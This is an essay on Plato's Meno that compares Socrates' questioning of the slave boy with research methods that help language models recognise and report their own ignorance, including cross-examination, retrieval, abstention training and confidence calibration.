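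Meno, a visitor to Athens, has often made long speeches about virtue, but when Socrates questions him, he finds that he cannot say what it is. In Lamb's translation on Perseus, he compares Socrates to the torpedo, a fish that numbs anyone who touches it. Socrates later defends the numbing by questioning a slave boy of Meno's. His main aim is to show that learning is recollecting what the soul already knows, but the first half of the demonstration does not depend on that theory.

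Socrates draws a square with two-foot sides in the sand, and the boy works out that its area is four square feet. A square twice as large would have an area of eight. When Socrates asks how long its sides would be, the boy replies, "Clearly, Socrates, double", which would make them four feet. Socrates points out to Meno that the boy now supposes he knows the answer.

Instead of telling the boy that he is wrong, Socrates draws the square with four-foot sides and asks how many of the original squares it contains. It contains four, so its area is 16 square feet, four times the original area instead of twice. The boy agrees that the right length must be between two and four feet and tries three, but that gives an area of nine square feet, not eight. Socrates asks again, adding that the boy may point to the line instead of giving a number, and the boy says that he does not know. Guessing more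 lengths would not have helped much, since the side is √8 feet, about 2.83, and no fraction equals √8. This side is the diagonal of the original square, which the boy later finds with Socrates' help.

Socrates says that the boy is better off, although he still cannot name the line. At the start he would have told anyone that the side must be twice as long, and he had no reason to look for another answer. Now he will be glad to search. Meno had objected earlier that nobody can search for what he does not know, because he would not recognise it if he found it. The boy does not have this problem, because he can test any line by working out whether its square has an area of eight.

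If Socrates had instead ordered the boy to reply "I do not know" whenever anyone asked how to double a square, the boy would have stopped giving the wrong answer but would still have believed it. He would have cut four-foot boards if Meno had asked him to build the square. After the questioning, he has given up two particular answers and has a reason against each. He can also work out that the side is longer than two feet and shorter than three, because the area of eight square feet lies between four and nine. He doubts only his answer to this one question and remains sure that three times three is nine. Training that replaces a model's wrong answer with "I don't know" is closer to the order than to the questioning, since the training example gives no reason why the answer was wrong.

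The boy is an unusually good pupil. Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, counts 21 people in the Socratic dialogues whose claim to wisdom Socrates examines. None of them turns out to be wise, but only seven accept that they are ignorant. The conversation continues after that only with Meno and the boy. Three others admit only that they cannot put what they know into words.

### The problem of the elenchus

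The boy recognised his mistake because it conflicted with other things he believed. He had answered that a side of four feet gives an area of eight, but he also believed that the larger square contains four of the original ones and that four times four is sixteen. Socrates has shown only that these three beliefs cannot all be true. Logically, the boy could have kept his answer and given up his arithmetic.

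According to the survey *Socratic Philosophizing* (2020), Vlastos asked in 1983 how Socrates can claim to have proved a statement false when he has only shown that it conflicts with premises he has given no reason to accept. Vlastos called this "the problem of the elenchus". In the *Charmides*, for example, Charmides says that temperance is restraint, then agrees that temperance is always a fine thing and that restraint sometimes is not. He drops his definition, but he could have withdrawn one of the other claims instead.

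How much a contradiction counts against an answer depends on how secure the premises are. If p, q and r cannot all be true, then

P(p) ≤ (1 − P(q)) + (1 − P(r))

If q and r are each 99% certain, p can be at most 2% probable, but if they are each 70% certain, p can be as much as 60% probable. The boy can count the squares in the drawing, so his premises are far more certain than his guess.

Vlastos proposed that Socrates relies on a further assumption, that anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation. On this assumption, Socrates could always find another premise if someone withdrew one to escape a refutation. Richard Kraut replied that Socrates has only a finite number of arguments, and that every proof starts from premises it does not prove. Vlastos conceded that the *Gorgias* is the only Socratic dialogue that gives any evidence for the assumption. Benson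 holds the more modest view that a contradiction shows only that the speaker lacks the knowledge he claimed. Davidson, in *Plato’s Philosopher*, an essay prompted by Vlastos's paper, agrees that the method "at best leads to consistency". He adds that people who make their beliefs consistent may lose true ones as easily as false ones.

Benson's weaker conclusion is enough to produce recognised ignorance, because a person can see that he does not know without learning which of his beliefs is wrong. The more serious difficulty is that a person whose false beliefs all agree will never meet a contradiction. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia but places its parliament in Canberra, a questioner can point to the conflict. If the model also places the parliament and the high court in Sydney, questions about Australian government will not expose the error. A wrong birth year for a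 minor poet may conflict with nothing else the model has learned.

Vlastos's assumption is doubtful as a claim about everyone's moral beliefs, but researchers can test a version of it on a model's factual errors. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. On 2,925 such questions, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37% of the time. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. One example describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers a choice between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi. If a model chooses Einstein, its own answer to the question of who formulated the theory could refute that choice.

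Such errors resemble the slip about Greenland's national animal, because the model already has what it needs to answer correctly. In double ignorance, there is less relevant knowledge for a questioner to draw on, but there may still be some. The boy did not know the right answer, but he knew enough arithmetic to rule out his wrong ones.

### One model questions another

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) built a cross-examination for models, taking the idea from courts of law rather than from Plato. One model, the examinee, makes a claim. A second model, the examiner, asks questions about the claim and follows up on the answers for up to five rounds, then declares the claim correct or incorrect. The examiner can be a copy of the examinee with different instructions.

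In their main example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When asked directly who the god of marriage is, it answers "Hymenaeus", and the examiner rejects the claim. Examiners asked six or seven questions on average. Some questions were rewordings of the original, and others were about things that would have to be true if the claim were.

The researchers tested ChatGPT and GPT-3, which are now far out of date. ChatGPT answered 77% of 1,000 TriviaQA questions correctly. When another copy examined each answer three times and the majority decided, it caught 81% of the errors (about 184 of 228). Of the answers it rejected, 84.5% were wrong, which implies that it also rejected about 34 of the 772 correct answers. Asking the model whether it was sure caught only 18% of the errors.

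The method caught deliberately false answers more often than the model's own mistakes. When the researchers told ChatGPT to invent false answers, the examiner rejected 87% to 99% of them, depending on the set of questions. It caught 76% to 84% of the model's own mistakes. An invented answer is likely to conflict with what the model says elsewhere, whereas a real mistake may be consistent with other mistakes the model makes.

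Cohen and colleagues found signs of such support when they read 96 of the examinations. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given at least one further wrong answer under questioning. They suggest that the model had learned a set of false statements that agree with one another. One examinee, for example, claimed that an octahedron has eight corners, and when questioned it added that three edges meet at each. Both statements are true of a cube. A better question was available, because for solids of this kind

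corners − edges + faces = 2

Eight corners with three edges each make 12 edges, since every edge joins two corners. If the model also says, correctly, that an octahedron has eight faces, the sum is 8 − 12 + 8 = 4 instead of 2, so its answers contradict each other. If it says six faces, the sum is 2, and its answers are consistent but describe the wrong solid.

Even a successful examination only leads the examiner to reject the examinee's answer. By the end, the examinee has named both Hera and Hymenaeus as the god of marriage, but nobody points out the contradiction and asks it to choose. Its parameters do not change, so it may well answer "Hera" again in a new conversation. Socrates, by contrast, made the boy draw each conclusion himself. Showing a model its earlier answer and asking it to reconsider is closer to what Socrates did, but in the delusions study this corrected confident errors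 less often than other errors.

### Rewording the question

Asking the same thing in several ways takes less skill than cross-examination, because the questioner doesn't have to find a premise that conflicts with the answer. But it is also less likely to expose a firm conviction as wrong. Socrates says that the boy would have given his wrong answer any number of times. The boy changed his mind when Socrates asked about the answer's consequences.

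Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models*, tried to detect ignorance by measuring how much a model's replies differed across five versions of a question. A small classifier used these differences to sort questions into three groups: ordinary exam questions, which Sahoo assumed the model knew; harder variants; and invented questions that combine two fields, such as biology and economics. The classifier was right 44.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance, and correctly identified only 19% of the ordinary questions. Sahoo labelled the questions by where they came from rather than by whether the model could answer them, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method can detect ignorance.

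Even a perfect classifier of this kind would miss an error that the model repeats in all five replies. When the replies differ, the system may withhold them or take a vote, and either way it overrides the model. Nothing prompts the model to revise its answer unless it is given its conflicting replies side by side, as the people in the *Sophist* are.

### Supplying documents

Retrieval gives the model outside evidence. A search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input, so the model's next-token probabilities depend on the passages as well as on what it has learned. A passage that names Canberra as Australia's capital can make "Canberra" more probable than "Sydney". This works even when all the model's relevant beliefs are false, which is when cross-examination fails.

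Retrieval also avoids the obstacle described in the *Sophist*, where a man must lose his conceit before he can learn. A model reads any passage a developer gives it, and in the delusions study retrieved passages reduced confident errors almost as much as other errors. A model can therefore learn the right answer without first admitting ignorance.

Whether a document changes the model's view depends on how long a view has to last. The document changes the model's probabilities, and the model may answer later questions in the same conversation consistently with it. But the parameters stay the same, so the error may return in the next conversation if the question comes without a document.

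Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that a model must be aware of its own uncertainty to decide when to search and how far to trust what it finds. Without that awareness, it may accept whatever appears in its input, including a false passage. They add that a low error rate may reflect good retrieval more than any awareness the model has of what it lacks. A model that is certain of "Sydney" has no internal reason to search. A developer can make the system search on every question, but then the search no longer shows that the model is inquiring.

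### Saying what is missing

Training can also require a model to identify what information is missing, as well as abstain. Abstain-R1, the small model that did comparatively well on the Minecraft questions, is trained this way. One problem in *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y, but never defines y. The model should reply "I don't know" and explain that y is undefined. An explanation that names some other gap does not count.

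Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 4,600 worked examples written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. For an unanswerable question, the reward was 0.3 for answering "I don't know", plus 0.7 if a second model graded the explanation as matching a reference. For an answerable question, the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for "I don't know". The table gives results on a test set of about 2,900 questions.

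| Version | Abstained, unanswerable questions | Abstained and named the right gap | Abstained, answerable questions | Right, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Starting model with five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Worked examples only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 53.3% |
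| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

The version trained with reinforcement learning alone abstained almost as often as the finished model but could seldom say why, naming the gap in 13% of its abstentions compared with the finished model's 81%. A test that counted only abstentions would hardly distinguish the two. Most of the ability to explain seems to come from imitating the worked examples, and just five examples in the prompt produce much of it. The reward for explanations added about five percentage points; a version trained without it named the right gap in 50.2% of cases.

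The training also lowered the share of answerable questions the model got right. Abstain-R1 scored ten points below the version trained without unanswerable questions, which got 67.5% right. However, Abstain-R1 was right slightly more often on the questions it attempted, at 72% compared with 68%.

Liang and colleagues deal only with gaps in the question or in what anyone could know, and their reward works against admitting a gap in the model's own knowledge. Let u be the chance that a question is unanswerable, *p* the chance that the model's answer is right if the question does have one, and *s* the chance that the judge accepts its explanation. The average rewards, leaving out a bonus for correct formatting, are

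abstaining: u(0.3 + 0.7s) − (1 − u)

answering: (1 − u)p

The poet had a birth year, so u is 0. Abstaining then scores −1, while even a wild guess scores at least 0. A model that learned this lesson perfectly would report an undefined y but still make up the poet's birth year.

### Certificates of ignorance

Sahoo trained a larger model, Qwen3-14B, to fill in a form he calls a structured ignorance certificate. It has four fields: a description of what is missing, a list of the concepts needed, a search query that might find them, and a number from 0 to 1 for how confident the model is that it does not know. The boy in the *Meno* could fill it in fairly well, since he knows he is looking for the side of a square with an area of eight.

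The training questions were the invented ones that combine two fields. Half the reward came from the overlap in wording between the search query and a list of reference concepts, 30% from naming enough concepts, and 20% from a valid form. On 735 new questions of the same type, 99.5% of the certificates were valid and nearly all listed at least four concepts, but the overlap of the search queries was only 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 questions also given to the untrained model, overlap with the reference concepts rose only from 0.0421 to 0.0436 after training, improving on 27 of them.

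These results show that the model learned to fill in the form. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model could have answered the question, or on its stated confidence in its own ignorance, so a model would lose no reward by issuing a certificate for every question, including ones it could answer easily. Sahoo has not yet tested whether the search queries lead to better answers, which would show whether the certificates help a system to inquire.

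### Rewarding a model for judging itself

Another method trains a model to report its own confidence accurately and to judge how well it has done so. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) have a model attach a confidence score to each sentence it writes. They estimate its inner confidence from how consistent its repeated answers are. A score is "faithful" if it is close to that estimate.

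The model also predicts what share of its scores are faithful. If F is the true share and F′ the prediction, the quality of its self-judgement is

Z = 1 − (F′ − F)²

Among several replies to one question, those with more faithful scores than average receive a positive learning signal, which the method multiplies by 1 + Z. Suppose two replies each have faithful scores for three quarters of their sentences, and each would receive a signal of 0.2. If the model predicts 0.75 for the first, Z is 1 and the signal becomes 0.4. If it predicts 0.25 for the second, Z is 0.75 and the signal becomes 0.35. The model therefore learns a little more from replies it has judged correctly.

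The researchers trained the models on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested them on ten datasets, including mathematics and science. They measured faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.60 to 0.77 with ordinary reinforcement learning and to 0.84 with the feedback on self-judgement. Qwen3-8B fell from 0.54 to 0.51 without the feedback but rose to 0.83 with it. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to help them. Accuracy did not fall, and Llama's rose from 31% to 41%. The improvement on subjects absent from the training is encouraging, because the abstention methods that Terven and colleagues tested carried over poorly.

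But a consistent error counts as a confident one here. If a model answers "Sydney" every time, its estimated inner confidence is 1, so the most faithful score it can give is also 1. The reward includes a separate term for matching confidence to accuracy, which should favour a lower score. The two terms therefore conflict in cases of double ignorance, and Liu and colleagues do not report results for such errors separately.

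### Graded uncertainty instead of a choice

Gal Yona, who also worked on the metacognitive feedback, argues with colleagues that models should not have to choose between answering and abstaining. They hold that most progress on factual questions has come from giving models more knowledge, not from making them better at recognising its limits. Abstaining discards right answers as well as wrong ones, because published confidence signals separate the two imperfectly, typically with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%, reducing errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. The loss fell to about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and became negligible only at 0.95 or more.

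One proposal is to count only confident errors as hallucinations and to have models hedge when they are uncertain. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers and is well calibrated. If it abstains, the user loses 60 right answers. If it states them all as fact, the user gets 40 errors without warning. If it marks each answer as uncertain, the user gets every answer and knows to check. The model only has to match its words to its own confidence, without identifying which answers are wrong. Researchers can measure that confidence without checking the answers against the facts.

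The proposal suits unsupported assertions well. A model that gives 1861 a probability of 9% could say that the poet was born around 1860 but that it is unsure of the year. This is more useful than "I do not know" and more honest than "1861". The hedges must match the model's confidence in each answer, because hedging every answer equally doesn't help the user decide what to check.

The proposal has almost no effect on double ignorance. A model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 97% reports its state faithfully when it says that it is sure, even though that state is what the *Laws* calls a conceit of wisdom. Yona and colleagues accept this. They call such errors "honest mistakes" and leave them to efforts to give models more knowledge.

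Good hedging might even make these errors more dangerous. Suppose a model gives 700 answers plainly, of which 5% are wrong, and hedges another 300. A user who learns that the hedges are reliable may stop checking the plain answers and miss all 35 errors. This is no reason to prefer abstention, because the user would miss the same 35 errors if the model abstained on the 300 uncertain answers instead of hedging them.

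Part of the difficulty may lie in how researchers measure a model's inner confidence. Yona and colleagues define it by whether the model would give conflicting answers if asked again. Researchers using probes have found signs of error in the hidden states behind some answers that a model repeats every time, so this definition makes those answers look more certain than the hidden states suggest. A model that learned to use such signs as well could hedge some errors that it now states flatly. It would still need a document or a better-informed examiner to recognise errors that leave no internal sign.

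An examiner would also benefit from accurate reports of confidence. Socrates tells the boy to "always answer just what you think", because his questions can test only the opinions that the boy really holds. A model that has learned to write "perhaps Sydney" out of general caution hides how confident it is in the wrong answer. If it reports 97% confidence instead, developers can collect such reports and check a sample of the most confident answers against documents. A system that searches only when the model is unsure would never check those answers.
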